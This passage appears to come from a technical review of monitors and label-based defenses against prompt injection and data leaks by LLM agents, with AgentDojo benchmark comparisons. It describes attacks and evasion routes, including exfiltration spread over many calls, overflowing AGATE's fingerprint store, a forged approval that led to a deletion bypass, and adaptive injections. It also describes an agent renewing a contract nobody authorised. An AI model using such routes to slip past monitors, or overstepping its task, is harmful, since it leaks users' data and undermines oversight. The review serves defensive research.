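The benchmarks simulate their tools, so none of these tests used the virtual machine's boundary. Instead, an adapter passed each tool call to Kairos, and the policy specified which argument contained the destination. At a real boundary, Kairos can read a request to a mail server, but someone has to specify where the recipient appears in it. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that a policy written for files and network requests can't express every rule that a policy for tools can.

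### Controlling where private data goes

PACT's trust levels protect integrity but do little to protect secrets. In the GitHub demonstration, the pull request went to the repository the owner had asked about, and its text contained the private facts. PACT would accept the repository as a target because it came from the user, and would accept the text as content. It could stop the leak only if the contract forbade private repositories as a source for that text.

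*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies leaks to outsiders who ask an agent for help. In one attack, an outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about someone's health, and asks the agent to delete the entries that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but the outsider learns which facts are true from the entries that remain.

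The FlowSeal defense labels each private record with its owner, based on information such as an email's sender or a document's sharing list. After the agent reads a protected record, the agent's context carries a restrictive label. Code outside the model then intercepts every call that writes or shares data and checks the destination. It allows recipients the owner trusts and blocks those the owner has banned. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the proposed output with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

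The deletion attack leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent that relied on detailed privacy instructions, but only 2.3% from one with FlowSeal. The separate model is essential to this result. In tests with a different attack, leakage rose from 0.5% to 24.9% when Shim and colleagues replaced every verdict from the model with "safe". When they always blocked instead, the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks.

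The separate model's main weakness is that it can miss paraphrased secrets. FlowSeal also holds back data that it should release. When the owner was willing to consent, it delivered 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defenses. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection, so their results don't show whether planted text could mislead the separate model. They also criticize FIDES for leaving enforcement to the language model, but in Costa and colleagues' paper, the loop checks each call before running it.

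Whether a disclosure is acceptable can also depend on its purpose. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, had models draft a product offer with access to an invented customer's age, gender, income and occupation. In most sessions, a memo claimed with varying urgency that the offer needed these details. In 40 of the 90 sessions where instructions restricted the use of these details, the model still copied at least one into its proposed tool call.

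Dong and colleagues' monitor checks the combination of a piece of data, its source, the purpose of the task, the destination and the argument that would carry the data. A customer's occupation might be acceptable in a support request but not in a message to a marketing service. The monitor takes the purpose from the task and the destination from the tool's registration, so the model can't change either by describing the call differently.

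The monitor detects exact values and the results of registered calculations. For instance, if a registered rule turns an income of $175,000 into the category "premium", the monitor can block that word in a marketing call even though the income doesn't appear in the call. It might also block a call that uses "premium" for an unrelated reason. It doesn't detect paraphrases or the results of unregistered calculations.

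The monitor blocked every prohibited call in two small tests with prepared calls, 12 in one and 9 in the other, and allowed the 3 authorized calls. The tests relied on complete records of where each value came from and on values the monitor could recognize, so they show that the check works but don't measure how often it would catch a leak from a working agent.

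## Harm from combinations of permitted values

An agent can do harm without breaking any rule. A call may use a permitted tool, take every argument from an acceptable source, and contain only values whose labels permit their release, yet still do something nobody meant to allow. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), lists this among the failures to test for and describes it as approved capabilities that combine into an unintended business effect.

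Facts that are harmless alone can together identify a person. Individually genuine values can be paired incorrectly. One tool can read a secret and send it before the monitor updates the secret's label. An agent can also spread a harmful effect over many calls that each look harmless.

### Public facts that identify a person

Suppose a hospital removes the names from its patient records and lets an agent look up individual fields. The hospital labels every field public because many people share any one ZIP code, birth date, sex or diagnosis. The agent then posts all four values for one patient. The join of four public labels is public, so the monitor allows the post.

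Someone with a voter list may now be able to name the patient. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes buying the list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, more than six per voter, and many voters therefore have a unique combination.

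Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that the combination of ZIP code, sex and full birth date was probably unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found only 63% using the 2000 census. Golle also got 61% for 1990, so changes in the population don't explain the gap. It may exist because the 1990 ZIP code data grouped ages into five-year bands, but Golle couldn't confirm this without more details of Sweeney's method. The lower figure is safer to use because Golle published the full calculation.

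The calculation also explains why so few facts are enough. If n people share a ZIP code, a sex and a birth year, and birthdays fall evenly through the year, the expected share who have a birthday to themselves is

(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹.

For Americans under 50, the median group has about 200 people, which gives 58%.

A unique combination of values identifies someone only if another list links it to a name. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes a test of this on a project's volunteers, who had shared their DNA data without their names. About 579 of them had given a ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team used public records to name 241 of these, or 42%, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct if nicknames counted as matches.

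To state the problem formally, let ℓ(v) be the label of a value v, and let R(S) be the label that a set of values S ought to have when one reader receives all of them. The join gives

J(S) = ⊔ ℓ(v), taken over all v in S.

R(S) can't be less restrictive than J(S), because anyone who reads the set also reads each value in it. Aggregation is the case where the right label lies strictly above the join:

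J(S) ⊑ R(S) and J(S) ≠ R(S).

For the hospital's four fields, J(S) is public and R(S) is secret. More joins won't help, since joining public labels always gives public.

A monitor can't work out R(S) by examining the fields one at a time either. Sweeney gives a table of twelve patients in which six are white and five are women, but only one is a white woman. The rarity of a combination depends on the whole population and generally can't be predicted from how common each attribute is.

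Labels can handle a dangerous combination if someone has listed it in advance. Microsoft's label format allows a record to have a different label from its fields, so the hospital could mark the row private and each field public. This doesn't help if the agent fetches the fields in separate calls. A more general method is to label each field with its category and join the labels by taking their union. Once the agent has read all four fields, its context label is {ZIP code, birth date, sex, diagnosis}, and a prewritten rule at the sink can refuse any label that contains all four.

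The rule also causes label creep, because an agent that has read all four fields can't post even the ZIP code. An agent could also release the fields in separate conversations. To prevent that, the monitor would have to keep a running union for each recipient, but it still couldn't detect what recipients already have or tell each other.

A check on actions can search each outgoing message for the four kinds of value without tracking any data. It would stop the single post, but it would miss the same facts spread over four messages unless it also recorded what each recipient had received.

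Releasing less detail is often better. Golle found that only 0.2% of Americans are uniquely identified by ZIP code, sex and year of birth, and 4.2% if the month of birth is included. A sanitizer that reduces birth dates to the year would therefore remove most of the risk from these three fields. Other fields can make people identifiable again. The hospital records that Illinois distributed had 50 fields, including the hospital and the dates of admission and discharge.

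### Genuine values in the wrong pairing

Alex asks an agent to send Priya and Marco their performance reviews, and the agent sends each person the other's review. Alex supplied both recipients, and both reviews are genuine files. Fan and colleagues' PACT checks one argument at a time, so its contract for the email tool accepts each address as a target and each review as content.

Separate checks on recipients and documents allow any acceptable recipient to be paired with any acceptable document, including pairs the user did not authorize. If ten employees should each receive their own review, the checks allow 100 pairs, of which only 10 are authorized.

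Confidentiality labels can stop this mistake. If Priya's review has the label {Alex, Priya}, the agent can't send it to Marco. But as in the mailbox example, an agent that has read both reviews can't send either one. Kravchenko and colleagues include a task like this in Bench-Corp, where the agent has to deliver each review only to its subject. An agent can do this with labels by handling each review in its own branch, so that the two labels never join.

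Reader sets help only when the harm is a disclosure. Suppose a company owes $900 to a cleaner and $9,000 to a builder, and its agent swaps the amounts. The payees and amounts all come from trusted records, so the integrity labels are correct and the payments pass.

To catch this error, a policy has to check the payee and the amount together. Progent can do so with one rule for each permitted combination. A monitor that records provenance could instead require both values to come from the same invoice. An approval can also cover the whole call. In AGATE, a monitor by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), an approval applies to one session and to a digest of the tool and all its arguments, so a changed amount or recipient needs a new approval. AGATE's advance permissions are looser because they accept a request if any of its targets matches, so a message to one approved recipient and one stranger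 could pass.

An action can be wrong even when it uses the right combination of values. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but renewing the contract is a legal commitment that nobody asked for. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

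PACT's guarantee also doesn't cover dangerous calls with trusted values. For example, an agent might delete a folder that the user mentioned for another reason. The FIDES loop would block the deletion if planted text had prompted it, but not if the agent had read nothing untrusted and made the mistake on its own.

### A tool that reads and sends in one call

A monitor usually updates the context label after a tool returns its result. That is too late if the tool has already sent the data somewhere.

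One Bench-Corp task centers on a tool called `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential packet from the finance system and emails it. The user asks the agent to share the packet with outside counsel, whose address is external, but only internal staff may read the packet. A simplified version of the case has two kinds of reader:

| | Label checked | Is the external recipient in it? | Verdict |
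|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the context label before the call | {internal, external} | yes | allowed |
| Check on the label the call would produce | {internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal} | no | refused |

The agent has read nothing confidential when it proposes the call, so the first check passes and the packet leaves the company. The context label then becomes {internal}, which is correct but too late to stop the leak. APPA uses the second check, which relies on the label the tool declares in advance. Kravchenko and colleagues use this case to prove that checking only the earlier label can't prevent leaks through such tools.

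The proof depends on an accurate declaration. APPA checks the actual result before adding it to the conversation, but if the tool read more than its declaration covered, the email has already been sent, and this second check can only protect later calls.

A simple rule against sending after reading would also let this call through, because the monitor has no earlier read on record. An action check can stop the leak by allowing the tool to email only internal addresses, which works well if the tool always shares confidential packets. If it can share any file, the permitted recipients depend on the file, and the policy needs something equivalent to the file's label. Either way, someone has to know that a tool with "share" in its name also reads. A developer can avoid the problem by splitting the tool into one that reads and one that sends, so that the monitor can update the label between the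 two calls.

### Harm spread over several calls

Zhang and colleagues begin with a maintenance task. A guide tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and put it in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of domain names. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's access credential, and putting it in the record lets whoever controls the domain read it.

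A context label handles this case if someone has labeled the file correctly, because the label persists from the read to the update. Without a label, the attack's success may depend on how harmless the data looks. In tests without AGATE, agents on two platforms stopped or cleaned up four workflows that would have sent out credentials. Agents on both platforms carried out another workflow, which placed a value resembling a checksum, a routine code for verifying files, in an outgoing request. The workflows also differed in other ways, so the disguise may not fully explain the difference in results.

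AGATE connects one call to the next with three kinds of record:

- **Approvals:** each covers an exact call and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Text that merely states that the user approved something has no effect.
- **Sources:** AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of what the agent reads and searches for them in data that is about to cross a protected boundary.
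- **Effects:** AGATE groups calls by their target, such as the path of a file or the host and path of a web request. If a call across a boundary repeats an earlier target, AGATE requires additional approval, even if the content has changed.

Suppose an operator allows an agent to use a web tool freely, and the agent sends a customer list to one address in ten parts. If the agent has reworded the list, the source check may not recognize any part. But the second request has the same target as the first, so the record of effects, which holds about 128 recent targets, triggers a review. Two harmless updates to that address would also trigger a review. An attacker could avoid the repetition by using ten different addresses, or by spreading the parts over several sessions, since each session has its own record.

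The source check has similar limits. It stores at most 20,000 pieces of text and discards the oldest first. One document can take up 512 of them, so about 40 long documents could fill the store and push out a secret that the agent read earlier. The design also includes decoding common encodings before searching, but the tested version didn't do this.

Zhang and colleagues report 153 attack-chain records, which describe what agents did when they received the attacks, in many cases without AGATE. The total is therefore not a count of attacks that AGATE blocked. In one set of runs, where the attack's purpose was visible in the text, agents carried out 12 of 46 attacks and refused 24. In another, with routine wording and the harm hidden in the structure of the task, they carried out 23 of 52 and refused 9. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that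 models are worse at refusing harm when each step looks ordinary.

The evidence about blocking comes mainly from twelve simulated business workflows. The agent made the targeted kind of call in all twelve on a platform where AGATE could only record its findings, and in two on a platform where AGATE could refuse calls. Because the platforms differed, these results don't isolate AGATE's effect. Of the two calls, one was a legitimate message and the other was a real bypass. In the bypass, the agent was cleaning up a mailbox and had read a forged approval for permanent deletion. AGATE refused a call because of the data in it, but the agent then rewrote the arguments, and a later call to the deletion tool went through.

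AGATE also refused eight calls across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the refusals to ordinary reuse of file content, two to mistaken matches on file names, and one to a transfer that actually matched a rule. They didn't measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

They want a policy to give the same verdict however an attacker divides a harmful effect into steps, a property they call decomposition invariance. They say their experiments don't establish it. For example, their account of how AGATE would block the DNS case is based on analyzing the design, not on a test.

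Repeated calls can cause harm even when all their arguments are trusted. If payments under $1,000 need no approval, an agent can make ten payments of $900. AGATE can cap the total under one advance permission, but separate permissions don't share a cap. APPA can forbid a second release of the same item by checking its log of completed effects. The log omits calls whose outcome is uncertain, so an email that went out just before a timeout could go out again. AGATE instead uses up a permission before the call runs, so a failed call also counts.

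### The Chinese Wall

Finance has long had rules that make a person's permissions depend on what they have already read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized one for analysts who advise competing companies. An analyst who has inside information about one oil company must not see another oil company's files, but may still advise a bank.

Their model sorts files into company datasets, and datasets into conflict-of-interest classes such as "banks" or "oil companies". A table records which files each person has read. Write x for a file's class and y for its dataset. A person may read file r only if, for every file c that the person has already read,

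x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r.

A new analyst can therefore start with any company's files. After reading Oil Company A's files, the analyst can read Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had read Oil Company B's files first, the wall would have blocked access to Oil Company A's instead. A firm that advises five competing oil companies needs at least five analysts.

Restricting reads isn't enough, because one analyst could copy Oil Company A's secrets into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works on Bank A and Oil Company B would find them. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid anyone who can read one company's confidential data from writing to another company's dataset. Under this severe rule, an analyst who has read confidential data from an oil company and a bank can't write to either one's files. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) relaxed the rule by letting the conflicts change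 as information moves, which adds more walls.

Brewer and Nash argued that the Bell–LaPadula model can't express this policy. If the model gives each analyst a fixed set of permitted datasets, the analyst has no free choice, and if it permits every dataset, nothing stops the analyst from reading conflicting ones. Sandhu responded with a lattice-based approach in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992), and Sandhu's slides *The Chinese Wall Lattice* note that the policy needs some kind of dynamic labeling. An agent's context label is dynamic in this sense. If it lists the datasets the agent has read, the monitor can add the next dataset to the list before each read and refuse the read if any two conflict. The category labels for the hospital's fields work the same way, except that the refusal comes at the release instead of the read.

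Invariant Labs' rule for the GitHub attack is a strict Chinese Wall in which every repository conflicts with every other. A milder version could borrow from Brewer and Nash's model, which lets everyone read "sanitized" data that doesn't reveal the company it came from. If public repositories were treated the same way, the agent could read any number of them and one private repository, so it could copy a fix between two public projects. The model's rule on writing would still stop the agent from posting publicly after it had read private files.

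Exempting sanitized data is safe only if the sanitizing works. Brewer and Nash assumed that it does and set aside the problem of inference. Sweeney's results show how easily that assumption can fail.

Agents also raise the question of who or what the wall should restrict. Brewer and Nash apply the rule to a person, because someone could otherwise read two competitors' files by opening them in different programs. An agent that starts a new conversation with no stored memory keeps nothing from earlier ones, so a wall around each conversation can keep two clients' secrets apart inside the model, but a user who reads both answers can still combine them.

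### Rules about combinations of abilities

A much coarser approach is to limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three of them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a broader version into a design rule, under which an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a session:

| | Willison's trifecta | Meta's rule |
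|---|---|---|
| What comes in | content an attacker may control | untrustworthy inputs |
| What the agent can reach | private data | private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | communicate externally | communicate externally or change state |

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally should have human approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, spam could hijack an email assistant and make it forward the user's inbox. A developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require approval for messages to anyone but trusted recipients.

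These rules require no labels and no analysis of individual calls. Willison emphasizes that users combine tools from different vendors, and that no vendor can protect them from the combination. The rules suit this problem. A single tool may even have all three abilities, as GitHub's server did. External communication is easy to overlook, since just loading an image or showing the user a link can send data out.

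The rules are strict because they depend on what an agent could do rather than what it has done. An agent that can access public and private repositories and is allowed to post has all three abilities from the start. Under Meta's rule, it needs supervision even if it reads only public files. Microsoft's labels block public posts only after the agent has read both untrusted and private material, so an agent that stays within public repositories can work unattended.

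Meta allows an agent to change its abilities during a session. The agent can first browse the web without access to private data, then permanently give up communication and gain access to internal systems. Text planted on a web page would still be in its context. By Meta's definition, the agent would also have to give up changing state. Otherwise, the planted text could make it delete internal records.

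The Rule of Two permits much of the harm described above. An agent that posts the hospital's four public fields needs only the ability to communicate. An agent that swaps performance reviews, or tells Marco the sales figures after reading only colleagues' mail, has private data and can send messages but has read nothing untrustworthy. An agent that redirects the summary of a public web page has untrustworthy input and can send messages, but has no private data. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or less severe results of prompt injection, and that users may approve warnings blindly.

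### What someone has to foresee

Every defense against a bad combination relies on someone having anticipated it. Labels and action checks require different foresight:

| Harm | What a labeler must know | What a policy writer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts identify a person | which categories are dangerous together | the same, and every call that could release them |
| A document goes to the wrong person | who may read each document | which document belongs to which recipient |
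| A payment has the wrong amount | nothing that a source label can express | which amount belongs to which payee |
| One tool reads and sends | what the tool may read | which recipients are safe for everything it reads |
| A secret leaves over several calls | that the source is secret | which calls contribute to the same effect |

When a secret has a known source, labeling it is easier than listing the dangerous actions. An agent with 50 tools can make 125,000 different sequences of three calls, and a policy writer who tries to list the dangerous ones will probably miss some. A labeler only has to mark the secret once, because sound propagation carries the label through every sequence.

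Labeling data loses its advantage over checking actions when the data is sensitive only in combination. Twenty categories form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and someone has to decide which of them to restrict. Checking actions works better when the action itself is harmful, such as a duplicate payment or a new contract, because no category of data distinguishes the harmful action from legitimate work.

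Labels and action policies both go out of date. A new tool can allow a sequence of actions that the policy writer never considered, and a user who has never read the policy may connect it. Labels can become wrong even if nobody changes the agent. For example, the hospital's fields may have been safe to release together until someone could buy a voter list for twenty dollars.

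## Security, task completion and effort in side-by-side tests

Most measurements of how often these defenses fail and how much useful work they prevent come from AgentDojo, the benchmark used for many of the results above. Its scores depend heavily on the model, the benchmark version and the policies each team wrote.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated four settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a named file. It also has injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting:

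| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For each pair, the software plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent will look while doing the user's task, such as an email or a hotel review. The standard attack is a message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. After the run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and the agent's reply to check whether the agent completed the user's task and, in a separate function, whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

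The benchmark produces three scores:

- **Utility without attack:** the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effects the attacker wanted.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks, so a security score means little without a utility score.

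The benchmark has grown since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs. The FIDES paper lists 36 injection tasks and the PACT paper lists 27, so counts of successful attacks can't be compared directly across papers.

### FIDES with GPT-4o and o1

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o. Without label-based policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks were therefore enough to stop the attacks, and hiding text in variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks with the checks on.

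The count of zero successful attacks involved some judgment. AgentDojo's code counted three successes against FIDES with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues read the runs and decided that none was real. They give several reasons for such disagreements across their tests. AgentDojo sometimes counted a call that the monitor had blocked, some attacks changed only the text of a reply, and sometimes the policy allowed the action even in an untrusted context, as with Slack messages that contain no links. An attacker who wanted such a message sent did succeed, so the result is best read as showing that FIDES stopped every attack that the policies forbade.

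AgentDojo supplies no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targeted it. This also gave the labels an advantage they would lack in a real deployment, because a company has no list of the places where attacks will appear.

The effect on ordinary work was large. These are the completion rates for GPT-4o with no attack under way, with an unweighted average of the four settings:

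| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues report that, under the same enforcement, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The GPT-4o figure is the percentage-point difference between 41.9% for the basic agent and 50.0% for FIDES. FIDES did worse than the basic agent in the travel setting, where the policies allow many tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text. The basic agent could use those tools freely, while FIDES had to handle variables for no benefit.

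With GPT-4o, FIDES scored 34 points lower on task completion than an agent with no defense. Some of that loss is intended, since the benchmark includes requests to follow instructions in an untrusted file. But the loss was still 23.7 points with the policy checks off, because GPT-4o handled the variables and the quarantined model badly. With o1, the loss with the checks off was only 6.3 points, which the paper's introduction reports without naming the model. A better model can therefore avoid most of the loss that comes from using the variables and the quarantined model, but it can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

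### Progent on newer models and other benchmarks

Progent's best-known result, a fall in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, was also measured with GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues later reported results for models that resist injections better on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it. With Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained against injections, the rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. Progent still stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked, but far fewer would have worked on these models than on GPT-4o.

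On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the model that drafted the policy allowed them. Handwritten rules removed these failures too.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), by an outside team, reran Progent on AgentDojo with handwritten policies and found no successful attacks in two runs per setting, confirming the earlier result. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking cases and 88.5% of workspace cases, about the same as with the paper's own defense. This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but the rerun did not test drafting a policy for a previously unseen request, which is the step most likely to go wrong.

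### PACT on five models

Fan and colleagues compared PACT with their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL in 2026. Unlike their controlled test, which supplied the correct provenance, this one made PACT infer where each value came from. Each cell gives the share of the 97 user tasks completed, then the share of attacks resisted:

| Model | No defense | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% / 92.6% | 19.6% / 88.9% | 11.3% / 100% | 18.6% / 100% |
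| Qwen-plus | 60.8% / 88.9% | 59.8% / 85.2% | 29.9% / 100% | 45.4% / 100% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% / 96.3% | 50.5% / 96.3% | 29.9% / 100% | 38.1% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% / 96.3% | 48.5% / 96.3% | 28.9% / 100% | 42.3% / 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% / 88.9% | 55.7% / 88.9% | 30.9% / 100% | 46.4% / 100% |

The security figures are much less precise than they look. They are consistent with a count of 27 attacks, not 629 pairs, so one attack changes the score by 3.7 points, which is the difference between 96.3% and 100%. The undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27. Even a perfect score on 27 independent attacks would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 10%.

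The paper also reports two different security rates for PACT on both Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, 100% in the table and 96.3% in the text. A separate ablation table also lists 96.3%, alongside the same 18.6% completion rate that PACT had with Qwen-turbo. The difference is one attack per model, but there were so few attacks that it could be half of PACT's benefit on Qwen-turbo.

The comparison of completed tasks is better supported. PACT completed 7 to 15 more tasks than CaMeL on every model, with the same or nearly the same security. It completed 2 to 15 fewer tasks than the models did with no defense.

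The FIDES column is weak evidence of how well FIDES itself works. Fan and colleagues' version never resisted more attacks than the undefended agent, and on two models it resisted one fewer. It also completed almost as many tasks as the undefended agent, and sometimes more. This suggests that the monitor rarely intervened, whereas Costa and colleagues' policies blocked every forbidden call and halved the basic agent's completion rate.

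CaMeL's scores also vary between studies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives CaMeL's own published result as 67% of AgentDojo tasks, more than twice what it achieved in Fan and colleagues' tests. Weaker models may explain part of the gap, but Zhou and colleagues also got low scores for CaMeL with four 2026 models (Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4). On the 21 Slack tasks, with no attack, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with its policies on and 13 to 17 with them off. Their own system, ELBA, completed 8 to 10 with policies on and 14 to 18 with them off. Slack is hard for CaMeL's design because many of its tasks are data-dependent.

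Fan and colleagues' wider tests show where tracking the origin of arguments stops being useful. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool calls, PACT and CaMeL both blocked all 1,598 attack calls, and the FIDES reimplementation blocked 68.1%. Results were much worse on Agent-SafetyBench, which includes manipulated browser pages and misinformation:

| Defense | Unsafe cases blocked | Harmless cases blocked |
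|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 72.0% | 57.9% |
| CaMeL | 78.3% | 71.5% |
| PACT | 74.7% | 60.7% |

All three blocked harmless cases nearly as often as unsafe ones. PACT was weakest on misinformation, where it blocked only 48.1% of cases. A false statement can do harm without supplying a recipient or a command, so checking the origin of the arguments does little to help a monitor catch it.

### Counting human approvals

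A completion rate counts a blocked call as a failure, although a person could often approve the call and let the task continue. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes defenses look worse than they are. Earlier papers compared a defended agent working alone with an undefended agent that could do anything without asking, but many products require approval for consequential calls.

They describe autonomy as the share of consequential actions an agent can take without human approval, but the measures they report are slightly different. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that fail the policy check and so need a person. The first measure adds up v(τ) over all the tasks the agent completes. The second is the completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

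TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / (number of tasks).

TCR@0 counts only tasks that the agent finishes alone, and TCR@∞ counts all the tasks it finishes with unlimited approvals. The basic agent in this comparison has no labels and asks about every consequential call. The AgentDojo results, averaged over repeated runs, include:

| Model | Agent | Completed alone | Completed with approvals | Total approvals |
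|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

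With GPT-5, adding only label checks to the basic agent reduced approvals from 52.0 to 40.4, because the monitor no longer required approval for calls it could show were safe. The overall completion rate stayed the same.

Prudentia's planning worked much better with stronger models. FIDES needed 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia with o4-mini and 5.7 times as many with GPT-5. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks on its own. An agent has to understand the policy to plan around it, and GPT-4o apparently didn't do this reliably.

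The total number of approvals covers only completed tasks, so an agent that fails at the tasks needing the most approvals will have a misleadingly low total. This may partly explain FIDES's 7.8 with GPT-4o. The completion rate at a fixed number of approvals avoids this problem.

Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents. It has simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, 21 attacker goals and two ways of delivering each attack. The user asks for one of only two things, posting a comment or upvoting a post. The results for GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini were:

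| | Basic, GitLab | Basic, Reddit | Prudentia, both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 14.6–29.2% | 36.1–61.1% | 0% |
| Approvals per task | 2.87–3.65 | 1.00–1.67 | 0 |

Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every case. With o3-mini on Reddit, for example, completion rose from 25.0% to 58.3% because the planted text no longer distracted the main model. In these attack rates, any diversion from the user's task counted as a successful attack, even if the attacker's goal failed.

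The zeros are largely due to the choice of tasks. An agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading what other users wrote on the page, so Prudentia could keep all user-written content hidden and never needed to ask for approval. Kolluri and colleagues expected FIDES to do about as well and left it out of the test. WASP is strong evidence that hiding text works for simple browser tasks, but the AgentDojo results are a better guide to how often an agent would need approval.

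### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Fixed attacks can make a weak defense look strong. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this in 2024 and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks tailored to each defense, but most of the scores above come from the standard fixed attacks. These are also dated. The Slack attacks all failed against Zhou and colleagues' four models even without a policy, so researchers can no longer use them to test whether a policy improves security.

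The danger is clearest for defenses that try to recognize malicious text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a study in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses against injections and jailbreaks. Many were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but adaptive attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) automates this kind of test. A language model receives a ranked list of earlier injections with the number of times each succeeded. It generates possible reasons for the failures, writes a new injection and tries it on the defended agent. The attacking model has no access to the user's request, the agent's model weights or information about which defense the agent uses. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked all the standard attacks but let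 through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. Five defenses had kept the success rate of the standard attacks near zero on that model, and AutoDojo found successful attacks against all of them except Progent.

Progent's result makes sense because rewording an injection doesn't change what the policy forbids, such as payments to strangers. An attacker has to use permitted calls or influence the model that updates the policy. The same reasoning applies to FIDES as long as its labels are correct, but less well to PACT, which sometimes relies on a language model to trace a value's origin.

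There is still little direct evidence for these designs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent on an open-weight model and reports that attack success stayed low, at 4.2% under a fixed attack and 2.6% under an adaptive one. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one, so the lower rate suggests either noise or a weak attacker. The paper leaves adaptive tests of CaMeL and FORGE, and tests with stronger models and attacks, to future work.

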